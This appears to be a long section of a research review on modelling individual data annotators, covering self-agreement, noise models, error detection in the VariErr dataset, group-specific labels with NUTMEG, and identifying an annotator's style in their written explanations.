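|---|---|---|
| Judgement, with logging | 56 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Spoken reasons | 309 seconds | 275 seconds |

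By these averages, the judgements took about 66 hours in total and the spoken reasons another 341. One person needed about ten hours to judge and explain 100 harmlessness items, and could have judged about 650 in the same time without explaining them. The logs took no extra time, but they often made imitations of the annotator less accurate, whereas the reasons made them more accurate.

If annotators give their reasons afterwards, explaining can't disturb the judgement. He and colleagues acknowledge that people may then partly rationalise a decision they have already made, even with a replay to remind them. In VariErr, annotators have to write a reason on the spot, so they may settle for whichever label is easiest to defend.

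Spreading the conversations across 21 people also left little overlap. The team divided each task into 70 batches of ten conversations and gave every batch to three annotators. Since 21 people form 210 pairs, each pair shared an average of one batch per task. No one judged the same conversation twice, which He and colleagues list as a limitation because a delayed repeat would show the highest accuracy an imitation could reach.

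### Annotators who learn on the job

Repeated labelling also shows that annotation changes the annotators. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied 25 psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. The annotators read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and picked out the techniques used from a list of 20. Each labelled 30 dialogues in the first week and about 174 others over the next two weeks, then labelled the first 30 again from scratch.

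On average across the techniques, 65% of the original labels reappeared. Flattery was fairly stable at 74.5%, while "liking", a vaguer technique, reached only 40.8%. The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, so comparing totals alone would have missed these differences. Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. This was modestly higher than the agreement between different annotators, which was about 0.32.

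Some changes were probably random, but others had a clear direction. The "labeling" technique became 46% more common and "liking" 25% less common, partly because annotators switched from "liking" to "labeling". They also became faster, from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes per dialogue, and more certain of their answers. The experts listed an average of 3.27 possible consequences of giving in to the influence, up from 2.28, while the other annotators' average barely changed. A model trained on an expert's early answers would learn to write shorter lists than one trained on the same expert's later answers.

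Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes mainly as growing competence, especially among the experts. Their evidence is that a language model detected techniques slightly better when shown 30 examples with the later labels than with the earlier ones, with overlap scores of 0.536 and 0.521. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because the test labels came from the same annotators in the weeks between the two rounds. The later examples may have matched the test labels better because the annotators had settled into their habits. The annotators had also attended a question-and-answer session after the first round, which could have changed how they understood the task.

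For imitation, the fact that a person's later answers differ from their earlier ones matters more than whether they are better. If a developer trains a model on someone's first 200 answers and tests it on their last 50, the model may lose points for failing to anticipate what the person learned. The developer can detect this by recording when each answer was given, and can see when the person's habits settled by spreading repeated items over the whole period.

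### Wording and order

The question itself can create differences that look personal. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten members of annotation teams. They distinguish five reasons a label can depart from the expected one: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. These need different remedies. Clearer instructions may resolve an ambiguity, for example, but won't remove a difference in values. High agreement doesn't guarantee a good question either, since annotators can all misread a vague instruction the same way.

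One VariErr item shows how an item's wording interacts with the answers annotators are allowed to give. In the premise, an avenue runs less than three blocks to the sea, and the hypothesis is "The sea isn't even three blocks away." Annotator 4 gave two labels, one for reading the hypothesis as less than three blocks and one for reading it as more. If the instructions had allowed only one label, the data would have shown a definite answer and no trace of the second reading. A model of this annotator would then have learned to be more certain than the annotator was.

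The order in which responses are shown matters most in comparisons. Suppose two annotators with the same tastes both pick the first response whenever they can't decide. If they see the responses in opposite orders, they will disagree on every pair that leaves them undecided, and a researcher could mistake this for a difference in taste. By varying the order between annotators, He and colleagues kept this habit from favouring one response overall. To remove its effect from a model of one person, the developer also has to know which order that person saw.

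### Reasons written by a chatbot

Annotators may also ask a chatbot to write or polish their reasons. This is a bigger problem for an annotator-specific model than for an aggregate label, where other people's votes limit one person's influence, because everything submitted under a person's code is treated as that person's own. It could even make the imitation look more successful, since a classifier can easily recognise a chatbot's recurring phrases. The annotator could then become easier to identify while the model learned less about them.

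A second round like VariErr's wouldn't necessarily expose reasons that annotators didn't write themselves, because they may sincerely approve of them. Explanations spoken while watching a replay are harder to outsource. Researchers can also use keystroke logs to detect pasted paragraphs, although a determined annotator could retype the text.

It is risky to judge from prose alone whether an annotator used a chatbot. Markiewicz and colleagues found that annotators' later answers were usually more detailed. When describing the intentions of the person exerting influence, annotators also moved from casual to formal language 194 times and from formal to casual only 74 times. A researcher who saw the same changes in another dataset might suspect a chatbot even if the annotators had only become more practised.

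## Telling stable differences between annotators from noise

Recording who gave each answer doesn't show which differences between annotators would recur. If one annotator calls an item a contradiction and another calls it neutral, they may read the sentences differently, or one of them may have been tired. A model can learn an annotator's way of reading, but it can't predict answers that depend on tiredness, and those answers make the pattern harder to learn.

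### Five influences on an answer

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model that psychologists and survey researchers have long used, in which every answer is a true value plus error. Someone who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours in one interview and four in the next. For annotation, the answer of annotator i to item j on occasion t depends on five quantities:

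answer_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

- μ_j is the reading of the item that annotators share.
- δ_ij is the difference between annotator i's own reading and the shared one.
- β_j is the item's difficulty, which affects everyone. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk.
- ρ_i is the annotator's general tendency, such as strictness or a lack of medical knowledge, which carries over from item to item.
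- σ_ijt is momentary noise, for instance from fatigue or distraction.

The function f turns these quantities into a probability for each label. The sum μ_j + δ_ij represents the answer the annotator believes is right, and the other three quantities affect how reliably the annotator expresses that belief.

Chew and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary annotators who decide on two occasions whether a remark is offensive:

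| Remark | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're being ridiculous." | offensive, offensive | not, not | Personal reading: they draw the line in different places |
| "Oh, that's just perfect." | offensive, not | not, offensive | Difficulty: the meaning depends on missing context |
| "Whatever you say, boss." | offensive, offensive | not, not | Tendency: both find sarcasm offensive, but annotator 2 keeps missing it |
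| "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | not, not | offensive, not | Noise: annotator 2 slips once |

The first time, the annotators disagree about all four remarks. The second time, both repeat their answers for "ridiculous" and "boss", while at least one of them changes their answer on the other two. But "ridiculous" and "boss" still show the same pattern of answers, even though annotator 2 has a different view of one remark and has misunderstood the other.

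### Why one answer per item is not enough

If each person answers each item once, δ and σ both take a new value for every answer. An unusual answer could come from an unusual reading or from a slip, and the data fit both explanations equally well.

Suppose two groups of annotators answer yes or no to the same items. In the first group, everyone's views are fixed, but on each item a random 10% of people hold the minority view. In the second, everyone shares the same view of each item, but each answer has a 10% chance of being a slip. Two members of either group disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of items, so a single round of answers looks the same in both. If everyone answers again, members of the first group repeat all their answers, while members of the second repeat 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them.

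Real views are rarely scattered at random like this. An annotator who always takes "may" to mean "probably not" will apply that reading to many items, so a model can learn the habit from one answer per item. If the model then predicts the person's new answers better than a model of the group does, the habit was stable. If it doesn't, the model may have missed a stable view or there may have been none to find, and the developer can find out which by having the annotator label the same items again.

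Repeated labels from the same annotator also help with the circular reasoning that Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*. Researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is valid. Gruber and colleagues suggest looking at variation within each annotator as well as across annotators. People may answer a subjective question very differently while each gives the same answer every time, whereas an ambiguous item also makes individuals change their answers.

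### The most a model can achieve

Suppose a person has a fixed yes/no view on every item and reports it correctly 90% of the time. If asked again, they will give the same answer on 82% of items, as in the example above. Another person with the same views and the same reliability will disagree with them on 18% of items, even though there is no difference between them for a model to learn. A model that knows the person's views perfectly will match 90% of their new answers, and no model can do better because the errors are unpredictable.

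This ceiling is higher than the person's self-agreement. A model that replayed the person's earlier answers would match 82% of the new ones, because it would copy the old slips. A model that infers the person's underlying view can therefore predict their new answers better than their earlier answers do.

However, self-agreement of 82% doesn't always imply a ceiling of 90%. Someone might be certain about 64% of items and answer the other 36% as if tossing a coin. Their self-agreement is 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82, and a model can't match more than 82% of their answers either, because it can only guess on the undecided items. For yes/no questions in general, if s is the share of answers a person repeats, the ceiling lies between s and

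(1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

Where it lies depends on whether an annotator's slips are spread evenly across items or concentrated on a few. A developer can only find this out by having the same annotator label some items three or more times.

Noise also makes real differences look smaller. If two people hold different views on 10% of items, and each reports their view correctly 90% of the time, they will disagree on 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 24.4% of items. With identical views, they would disagree on 18%, so the real difference of 10 percentage points adds only 6.4 points of disagreement. To judge how different two annotators are, a developer should therefore compare how often they disagree with each other with how often each disagrees with themselves.

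### How often annotators disagree with themselves

Few researchers measure whether annotators give the same item the same label twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched the main archive of research on language processing, which then held more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported this self-agreement. More than half of these were about machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 didn't give enough information to determine how long annotators waited before labelling items again, and most of the others repeated items in the same session, when annotators may still have remembered their answers. In the two papers that compared different intervals, consistency fell as the interval grew.

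In their own test, Abercrombie and colleagues asked crowdworkers in the United States to label 50 items in each of four tasks and to label them again two weeks later. Of the 30 people who started, 16 finished both rounds of every task.

| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
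| NLI | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a word such as "it" refer to anything? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Annotators gave a different answer to about one item in four the second time, and the rate was similar for everyone. The items were harder than average because the team had chosen ones that earlier annotators disagreed on.

If chance alone separated annotators, they would agree with each other as often as with themselves. In all four tasks they agreed with themselves more, which suggests that some of their differences were stable, but annotators who remembered their first answers would also produce a gap. The gap is largest for NLI, at 14 percentage points. If slips fall evenly on the two wrong labels, the simple noise model gives rough estimates for NLI. Annotators reported their own view about 85% of the time, and two annotators held different views on almost a quarter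 of these disputed items. For offensiveness, the model estimates that two annotators held different views on about one item in eight, so personal readings differed more in NLI, even though it may look like the more objective task.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to diagnose individual items. They treat an item as subjective if people agree with themselves but not with each other, and as ambiguous, difficult or carelessly labelled if people do neither. If people agree with each other but not with themselves, which should be rare, the cause might be systematic errors or a shift in the whole group's values. By these criteria, 20% of the NLI items were subjective and 48% were ambiguous or difficult. To check this, two researchers read the items and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The researchers often disagreed, with agreement scores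 from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and their final classifications had no significant relationship with the annotators' measured agreement. The two measures can therefore show how much stable variation a task contains, but they don't reliably show why people disagree about a particular item.

How consistent annotators seem also depends on the measure. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar pairs of chatbot responses were on a five-point scale. If they had rated the same pairs again, a researcher might have counted any new rating within one point of the original as consistent. That standard would be lenient, because someone who chose ratings at random would meet it 52% of the time, or 78% of the time if they chose only among the three middle ratings. Modeling an individual requires a stricter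 standard, because this one would also count two annotators who always differ by one point as consistent with each other.

### Choosing which items to repeat

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) shows how the choice of repeated items can distort the result. Three annotators rated how subjective 1,000 texts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. Their new ratings correlated with each other at 0.678, but with their own earlier ratings at only 0.579 and 0.419.

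The annotators' second scores correlated more strongly with each other than with their own first scores, probably because of how the team picked the texts. It chose 220 of them because one annotator's first score had been more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. Some of those scores reflected firm views, but selecting the most extreme disagreements also selects many slips. The first scores for these texts are therefore unusually noisy while the second scores are not, so comparing the two makes the annotators look less consistent than they are. The high correlation between annotators in the second round also suggests that much of the original disagreement about these texts was temporary.

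Abercrombie and colleagues also chose disputed items, but they avoided this problem because the original disagreement came from other people. Both of their rounds came from new annotators, whose answers played no part in choosing the items. A developer who wants to measure one person's self-agreement should pick the repeats at random, or at least without looking at that person's first answers.

The Estonian annotators also described influences that would change their answers but not their views. One suspected that, after several subjective texts in a row, they had started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next text as more objective than they otherwise would have. This effect looks like noise if the order of items differs between rounds, and it could make annotators seem to agree if everyone sees the same order in one round. Both annotators recognised some texts but said they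 didn't remember how they had rated them, so memory probably didn't inflate their consistency much.

### Stable boundaries and unstable labels

A person can be consistent about one part of an annotation and inconsistent about another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert, Shvets, divided translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven functions in the story, such as "preparation", "exchange" or "return". Shvets annotated each myth three times, with five weeks to ten months between attempts.

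| Myth | Kappa for boundaries | Kappa for functions |
|---|---|---|
| *Inanna and Enki* | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| *Inanna's Descent* | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Gudea Cylinders | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Shvets put the boundaries in similar places each time but often gave the segments different functions. Shvets had devised the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't be the reason.

The changes also followed a pattern. In *Inanna's Descent*, two attempts seldom began the same function at the same place, but 30 times they began it one stretch of text apart, when chance would have produced about 12 such cases. The expert had kept much of the sequence and shifted it slightly. A line-by-line comparison counts every such shift as inconsistency, so it underestimates how much a model could learn about the expert. Shvets noticed the pattern before designing the test for it, which makes the result less certain.

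The study had only one reader, so it can't show that other people behave like this. But it illustrates why a developer should measure self-agreement separately for each part of an answer, since one ceiling for the whole annotation would have been too low for the boundaries and too high for the functions.

Shvets also suggests that unusually stable labels could reveal that a supposedly human annotation came from a language model. Three families of models were more consistent about functions than the expert, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. However, the models repeated the task almost immediately, while the expert waited weeks or months, so the comparison is not yet fair enough to justify accusing an annotator of using a model.

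### Sources of variation in VariErr

Few datasets with written reasons include true repeats. VariErr has a partial substitute, because each of its four annotators later judged everyone's reasons, including their own. Chew and colleagues used these judgements to estimate how much different sources contribute to variation. They modelled the log-odds that judge k accepts the reason that writer i gave for item j:

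log-odds = constant + writer_i + judge_k + item_j + pair_ik

The pair term shows whether a judge accepts a particular writer's reasons more often than expected from the judge's general leniency and the writer's general record. In a typical case, the probability of acceptance is about 91%. The table shows how much this probability falls if one source is a standard deviation less favourable than average and the others stay the same.

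| Source | Standard deviation | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's leniency | 1.08 | 76% |
| Item | 0.97 | 78% |
| Pair of writer and judge | 0.48 | 86% |
| Writer | 0.13 | 89% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual readings describe VariErr better than a single shared truth does, but the evidence is mixed. By their own criteria, individual readings should make the writer and pair terms vary much more than the items, yet the items vary more than either. The judges' leniency varies most and seems to be a stable trait, but a lenient judge does not necessarily read the items differently. The pair term is closer to a personal reading, and it accounts for about a tenth of the variance the model assigns to the four sources. It also includes the four cases in which people judged their own reasons, so it would pick up any tendency to favour their own writing.

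The numbers are also imprecise because there were only four annotators. Even if the model measured each annotator's leniency perfectly, four values with a standard deviation of 1.08 could easily come from a population whose standard deviation is anywhere from about 0.6 to 4. The analysis can describe these four people, but not how much annotators vary in general.

Another result concerns ambiguity. Chew and colleagues call an item ambiguous if annotators judged more than one of its labels valid. They then define an error in two ways:

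- By consensus, an answer is an error if it departs from the label whose reasons received the most acceptances. On ambiguous items, the odds of such an error were nine times as high, which raises its probability from roughly 6% to 35% for a typical item.
- By self-assessment, an answer is an error if the annotator later rejected their own reason for it. On ambiguous items, the odds of such an error were about a third lower.

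On ambiguous items, people departed from the consensus more often but were more satisfied with their reasons, as one would expect if they had real but different readings. But the definition of ambiguity produces some of this pattern automatically. If someone gives a minority label and later stands by it, that is enough to make the item ambiguous. If they and everyone else reject the label, the item may not count as ambiguous. Answers that people stood by are therefore more likely to end up in the ambiguous group.

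The analysis also can't measure momentary noise, because nobody in VariErr labelled an item twice. Chew and colleagues score the same answer in two ways and treat the scores as two occasions. One score uses only the label, and the other also uses whether the annotator still accepted the reason for it. Any difference between the two scores is weak evidence of whether the annotator would give the same label on another day.

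Finally, they warn that stable agreement between certain annotators "does not, by itself, prove epistemic pluralism", the idea that several readings are valid. Two people may accept each other's reasons because they share a shortcut, such as choosing entailment whenever the two sentences have many words in common. They may also have learned from the same training examples, or be the only experts in a group of novices. A model could learn any of these patterns, but only some would be worth preserving.

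### Errors that annotators recognise

Asking annotators to judge their own reasons is a more direct way to identify errors. In VariErr, annotators later accepted 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons, or 89%. They rejected 6% of their reasons for the neutral label, 16% for entailment and 18% for contradiction. On 188 of the 500 items, at least one annotator rejected a reason they had written.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues' stricter rule counts a label as an error only if everyone who chose it rejected their own reason for it. Under this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels given across the items were errors. Removing them lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the team kept only the reasons that the annotators who wrote them accepted.

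Agreement rose further, to 0.69, when the data were limited to reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Part of this increase comes from the filter itself, which removes whatever others disagree with, so not all of it can be credited to cleaner data. The writers themselves still accepted 92 of the 118 reasons for neutral that failed this test. Discarding these answers may be sensible when modeling the group, but they are among the most informative in the dataset for modeling one person.

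The same problem affects attempts to detect errors without asking the annotator. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had several methods rank the 878 labels by how likely they were to be errors, and then checked the top 100 on each list:

| Method | Actual errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Random order | about 15 |
| A small model's difficulty in learning the label | about 24 |
| Few of 100 crowdworkers chose the label | 35 |
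| Few of the four annotators chose the label | 42 |
| GPT-4 doubted the reasons | 46 |
| The other annotators rejected the reasons | 47 |

Even the best method was wrong more often than right. If a developer had deleted the 100 labels that the other annotators doubted most, 53 of those deletions would have removed a label that at least one annotator who chose it still accepted. The test dates from 2024, and newer language models may do better than GPT-4 did. But a model that is better at judging whether a reason makes sense won't necessarily be better at predicting whether its writer would stand by it.

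Self-judgements have weaknesses too. Annotators may reject their own reasons because other people's reasons changed their minds. They also varied widely in how often they did so. In Chew and colleagues' model, a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own reasons, while one a standard deviation more self-critical rejected about 21%. A high rejection rate may therefore mean that someone answered carelessly or reviewed their answers strictly.

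### One true label for each group

If a dataset has neither repeats nor self-judgements, researchers can look for disagreement that follows group lines. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, extend the approach of Dawid and Skene, which assumes one true label per item. NUTMEG allows a different true label for each group of annotators, and it assumes that answers arise in three steps:

1. Each group has one true label for the item, and all labels are equally likely beforehand.
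2. Each annotator j answers honestly with probability θ_j and then gives their group's true label.
3. Otherwise the annotator is "spamming" and gives a label according to personal habits that have nothing to do with the item.

The model then finds the group labels and values of θ that best explain the answers. Suppose three people from one group judge a remark. Each is honest 90% of the time and otherwise picks "offensive" or "not offensive" at random, so each gives the group's label with probability 0.95. Two answer "not offensive" and one "offensive".

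- if the group's label is "not offensive": 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0451
- if the group's label is "offensive": 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0024

The probability of "not offensive" is therefore 0.0451 / (0.0451 + 0.0024) = 95%. The model also gives the dissenting answer about a 95% chance of being spam, because an honest member of the group would never give it. But if people from a different group mostly answer "offensive", the model can accept that as their group's true label.

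Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 500 items, five answers per item, and 150 annotators split 80/20 into two groups. Older methods recovered the larger group's labels but did worse on the smaller group's as the groups disagreed more often, whereas NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both. Its estimates of annotator reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model with one true label per item. Developers who use MACE when annotators are divided may therefore mistake sincere annotators for careless ones.

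NUTMEG needs many more answers per item to recover the labels of a small group. When the smaller group made up 30% of annotators, five answers per item were enough to recover its labels with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, 15 answers per item were not enough to reach that accuracy. NUTMEG also overestimated how often the groups disagreed when they rarely did, so a small amount of apparent disagreement could come entirely from noise. The simulation followed the same rules that NUTMEG assumes, which favours the method.

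With real annotators, the results were mixed. Ivey and colleagues grouped people by age, gender, race or education and used NUTMEG to clean their ratings of politeness and offensiveness. They trained models on the cleaned labels and tested them on people whose ratings weren't used in training. For politeness, these models predicted each group's mix of answers better than models trained on majority votes, MACE labels or every individual answer. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference, which the team attributes to a lack of systematic variation between these groups in how they judged offensiveness in this dataset.

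Assuming that a group has a single view is a serious limitation when modeling one person. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary internally, and that their term "spam" covers any departure from the group's label. An annotator who sincerely and consistently disagrees with people of the same age or gender will therefore look unreliable. Treating each person as a group of one doesn't solve this if they answered each item only once, because the group's "true" label can then match whatever the person said. The same model could work if the person answered each item at least three times, with the repeated answers treated as if they came from different group members.

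### Errors that repeat

Repeated labels reveal slips, but not mistakes that a person makes every time. In another of Chew and colleagues' invented examples, an annotator without medical knowledge reads that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The claim is true, but the annotator marks it as false both times, so self-agreement is perfect even though the answer is wrong. Social scientists would call this measurement reliable, because it can be repeated, but not valid, because it is incorrect. Harvey and colleagues urge annotation teams to check reliability and validity separately.

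Systematic errors are a particular risk in annotator-specific training because a model most easily learns the mistakes an annotator makes consistently. Any test that compares the model's answers with that annotator's will then count these mistakes as correct.

One way to find such errors is to divide a judgement into parts and ask annotators about each part separately. The imaginary annotators who judged "Whatever you say, boss" both find sarcasm offensive, but one of them doesn't notice it. If asked separately whether the remark is sarcastic and whether sarcastic remarks are offensive, they would differ on the first question and agree on the second. Their disagreement is therefore about what the speaker meant, which more context could settle. This method works only when the developer can divide the judgement, and it takes more of the annotators' time.

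Written reasons can also expose a systematic error, as with the VariErr annotator who misunderstood "savor". Shown only the two sentences, that person might have given the same answer every time, but they withdrew it in a review where they could also read the other annotators' reasons. But if all four had misunderstood "savor" in the same way, they would probably have accepted each other's reasons, and neither the review nor a second round of labels would have revealed the mistake.

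## Finding an annotator's style in written explanations

People have habits both in the mistakes they make and in how they justify their answers. VariErr contains no repeated labels, but each of its annotators wrote hundreds of reasons, so researchers can look for habits that recur across items. A single reason shows little about an annotator's habits because most of its wording comes from the item.

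In one item from LiveNLI, the dataset by Jiang and colleagues, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of this stance. One annotator chose entailment because "most pundits" could mean a large following. Two chose neutral, one because "most pundits" might mean two out of three, and the other because pundits may follow him for some other reason. A fourth chose contradiction, reasoning that nobody wins a large following overnight.

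All four annotators wrote about pundits and followings. A program that compares texts by meaning would probably rate these explanations as similar to each other and unlike what the same people wrote about being sick of winter. Jiang and colleagues' instruction to refer to specific parts of the sentences encouraged this.

### Label habits and counted features

Chen and colleagues looked for signs of the individual annotator in several steps, starting with the labels. The four VariErr annotators, here called A, B, C and D, had pairwise kappas of 0.31 to 0.41, so any two of them gave the same label to roughly six items in ten. C chose neutral most often and entailment least often, while D chose contradiction most often. If the annotators had differed only through random mistakes, and had made them equally often, their totals for each label would have been similar.

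The next step was to describe each explanation by 20 features that a simple program can compute. They include the explanation's length, the share of modal verbs such as "could" and of hedges such as "perhaps", and whether the annotator used the first person, a negation or a word such as "because". Others measure punctuation and how many of the item's words the annotator reused. On average, A wrote the longest explanations, and C used modal verbs and the first person most often.

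To test whether such differences could be accidental, Chen and colleagues randomly shuffled the annotators' names among the explanations of each item 5,000 times. Shuffling within items ensured that a long or difficult item couldn't make one annotator look wordy. With the real names, authorship accounted for an average of 3.9% of the variation in a feature, compared with 0.6% after shuffling. At most one shuffle in 5,000 gave a figure as high as the real names did, and 15 of the 20 features passed the test individually.

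The habits are therefore real but weak. Authorship explains only about 4% of the variation in a typical feature, so the length of one explanation is almost no help in identifying who wrote it. Combining the features helps. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the 500 items and tested it on the explanations in the other half. It identified the correct author 50.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

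### Removing the item

When Chen and colleagues embedded the item, label and explanation together, a classifier identified the explanation's author only 41.9% of the time, although embeddings also reflect meaning and so should capture more than counted features. The classifier recognised annotator B in 23% of cases, no better than guessing. The embedding mostly represented the item, which is the same whoever explains it.

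An obvious remedy is to embed only the label and explanation, but the explanation still repeats words from the item. Let x be the embedding of the item alone and e the embedding of the label and explanation, both scaled to length 1. Chen and colleagues tried subtracting one from the other, e − x. They also tried a more careful method, which measures how far e points in the direction of x and removes only that part:

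r = e − (e · x) x

Here e · x is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The final step is to scale r to length 1.

For example, suppose the item is x = (1, 0) and two annotators' explanations are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Each has a dot product of 0.8 with the item. Subtracting 0.8 × (1, 0) from each leaves (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6), which become (0, 1) and (0, −1) after scaling to unit length. This removes the component the explanations shared and leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions.

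Plain subtraction would turn the first explanation into (−0.2, 0.6), or about (−0.32, 0.95) after scaling. The subtraction removes too much, so a trace of the item remains with its sign reversed. If the dot product is below 0.5, this reversed trace is larger than the original.

The table shows how often each method identified the author of a single explanation. The last column gives the share of variation in the item embeddings that a linear model could reconstruct from what was left.

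| What the classifier received | Correct author | Item recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Item, label and explanation | 41.9% | 50% |
| 20 counted features | 50.2% | – |
| Label and explanation, item subtracted | 52.5% | 32% |
| Label and explanation | 52.9% | 18% |
| Label and explanation, item's direction removed | 56.5% | 4.5% |

Most of the improvement, 11 percentage points, came from leaving out the item's text. Removing the text's direction added less than four more. The classifier was still wrong about more than four explanations in ten. It recognised annotator D in 66% of cases and annotator B in only 44%. Some of its success must come from the labels, which were part of the embedded text, so these figures don't measure the explanations alone.

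### Why averaging works

The classifier does much better with the average of several explanations by the same person. Suppose the embedding of a person's explanation of item i is the sum of three parts:

v_i = g + p + c_i

The first part, g, is common to everyone who does the task. The second, p, is what this person adds on average, and c_i depends on the item and averages out to zero over many items. The mean of m explanations is then

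g + p + (c_1 + … + c_m) / m

The personal part p stays the same size however many explanations are averaged, but the item parts point in different directions and partly cancel. If the item parts are independent and have typical length s, their average over m explanations has typical length s / √m. For example, if the item part has length 1 and the personal part 0.25, the item part is four times as large in a single explanation. With 16 explanations the two are equal, and with 50 the item part has shrunk to 0.14.

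Chen and colleagues found the pattern that this argument predicts. With the item's direction removed, accuracy rose as they averaged more explanations:

| Explanations averaged | Correct author |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% |
| 5 | 78.8% |
| 10 | 85.3% |
| 20 | 92.3% |
| 50 | 96.4% |

The first figure differs slightly from the earlier 56.5% because this test drew its explanations at random. With 50 explanations, removing the item's direction no longer mattered, as the label and explanation alone reached 97.0%. Embeddings that included the item's text reached 83.9%, up from 41.9% for single explanations. They probably scored lower because the item's text takes up much of the embedding, which leaves a smaller personal part.

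The 96.4% score is less certain than it looks because the test groups were far from independent. Each annotator's 160 groups of 50 were drawn from only about 230 explanations, so a typical explanation appeared in more than 30 groups, and a few unusual ones could have affected many of them. Classifiers trained on large averages also did poorly on single explanations, so a high score for groups doesn't mean that each explanation can be traced to its author.

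Averaging also favours habits that show up everywhere. An annotator who always takes "may" to mean "probably not" shows this only on items that contain "may". If one item in 20 does, the average keeps only a twentieth of the effect, even though the habit could determine the label on each of those items. To find the habit, a researcher would have to compare annotators on just the items that contain the word.

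### Topic as a shortcut

Researchers who try to identify who wrote anonymous texts have long had trouble separating style from topic. Someone who usually writes about theatre is easy to recognise by topic until they write about something else. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) measured this effect with Reddit comments, using models that judged whether two comments had the same author. The score, AUC, is the probability that a model rates a random same-author pair as more alike than a random different-author pair, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

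A model trained without control for topic scored 0.79 when the different-author comments came from anywhere in the data. It scored 0.58 when they came from the same conversation, where topic no longer separated the authors. Another model, trained on different-author pairs from the same conversation, scored 0.69 on this harder test.

VariErr controls for topic even more strictly, because all four annotators explained nearly the same items. If they had explained different items, averaging would have preserved differences in topic as well as style, and the 96.4% would be much weaker evidence of individual style.

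It is less clear how far researchers can separate style from topic. Wang's survey of research up to September 2026, *Authorship identification under domain shift*, describes a study of two Greek journalists who both wrote about culture and politics. Even the frequencies of common grammatical words varied with the topic. When the researchers kept only 22 measures that seemed neutral to topic, a classifier could no longer tell the topics apart, but its accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 96% to 93%.

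Hiding words that reveal the topic can also hide the author's style. In one comparison that Wang reviews, hiding proper nouns raised accuracy across topics from 70% to 80%, but hiding all common nouns in a collection of film reviews lowered it from 65% to 50%, presumably because people's choice of nouns is partly personal. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats the separation of style and content as an open question. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) warns that the separation may never be complete, because some aspects of writing belong to both.

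Chen and colleagues' method has a similar drawback. If A habitually quotes the premise and D never does, A's explanations will have a larger component in the item's direction. Removing that direction discards part of a real difference between A and D.

### Writing habits and reasoning habits

A classifier that recognises an annotator's explanations may have learned how they write, how they reason, or both. Writing habits include length, punctuation and favourite phrases, while reasoning habits include checking whether the premise supports every detail of the hypothesis and accepting that a sentence can have two meanings. A model that copies an annotator's phrases perfectly could still choose the wrong labels. It is more likely to predict their answers to new items if it has learned what they count as missing evidence.

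Chen and colleagues describe the four VariErr annotators as follows, based on the counted features, profiles written by language models and their own reading:

| Annotator | Way of reasoning | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | checks whether the premise explicitly supports the hypothesis | "context", "statement", "mention" |
| B | doesn't commit when a detail is missing | "not clear whether" |
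| C | keeps several readings open | "could", "maybe" |
| D | gives a short verdict | "irrelevant", "no info about" |

B writes that it is "not clear whether" a speaker wants lower taxes, and D writes that there is "no info about" a murder. Both are making the same argument, that the hypothesis adds something the premise doesn't contain, but a classifier could tell them apart by phrasing alone. C reasons differently when explaining that a man could have been grabbed by Jon but could also have slipped. However, C's frequent "could" is also one of the counted features, so that feature reflects both C's wording and C's tolerance of ambiguity.

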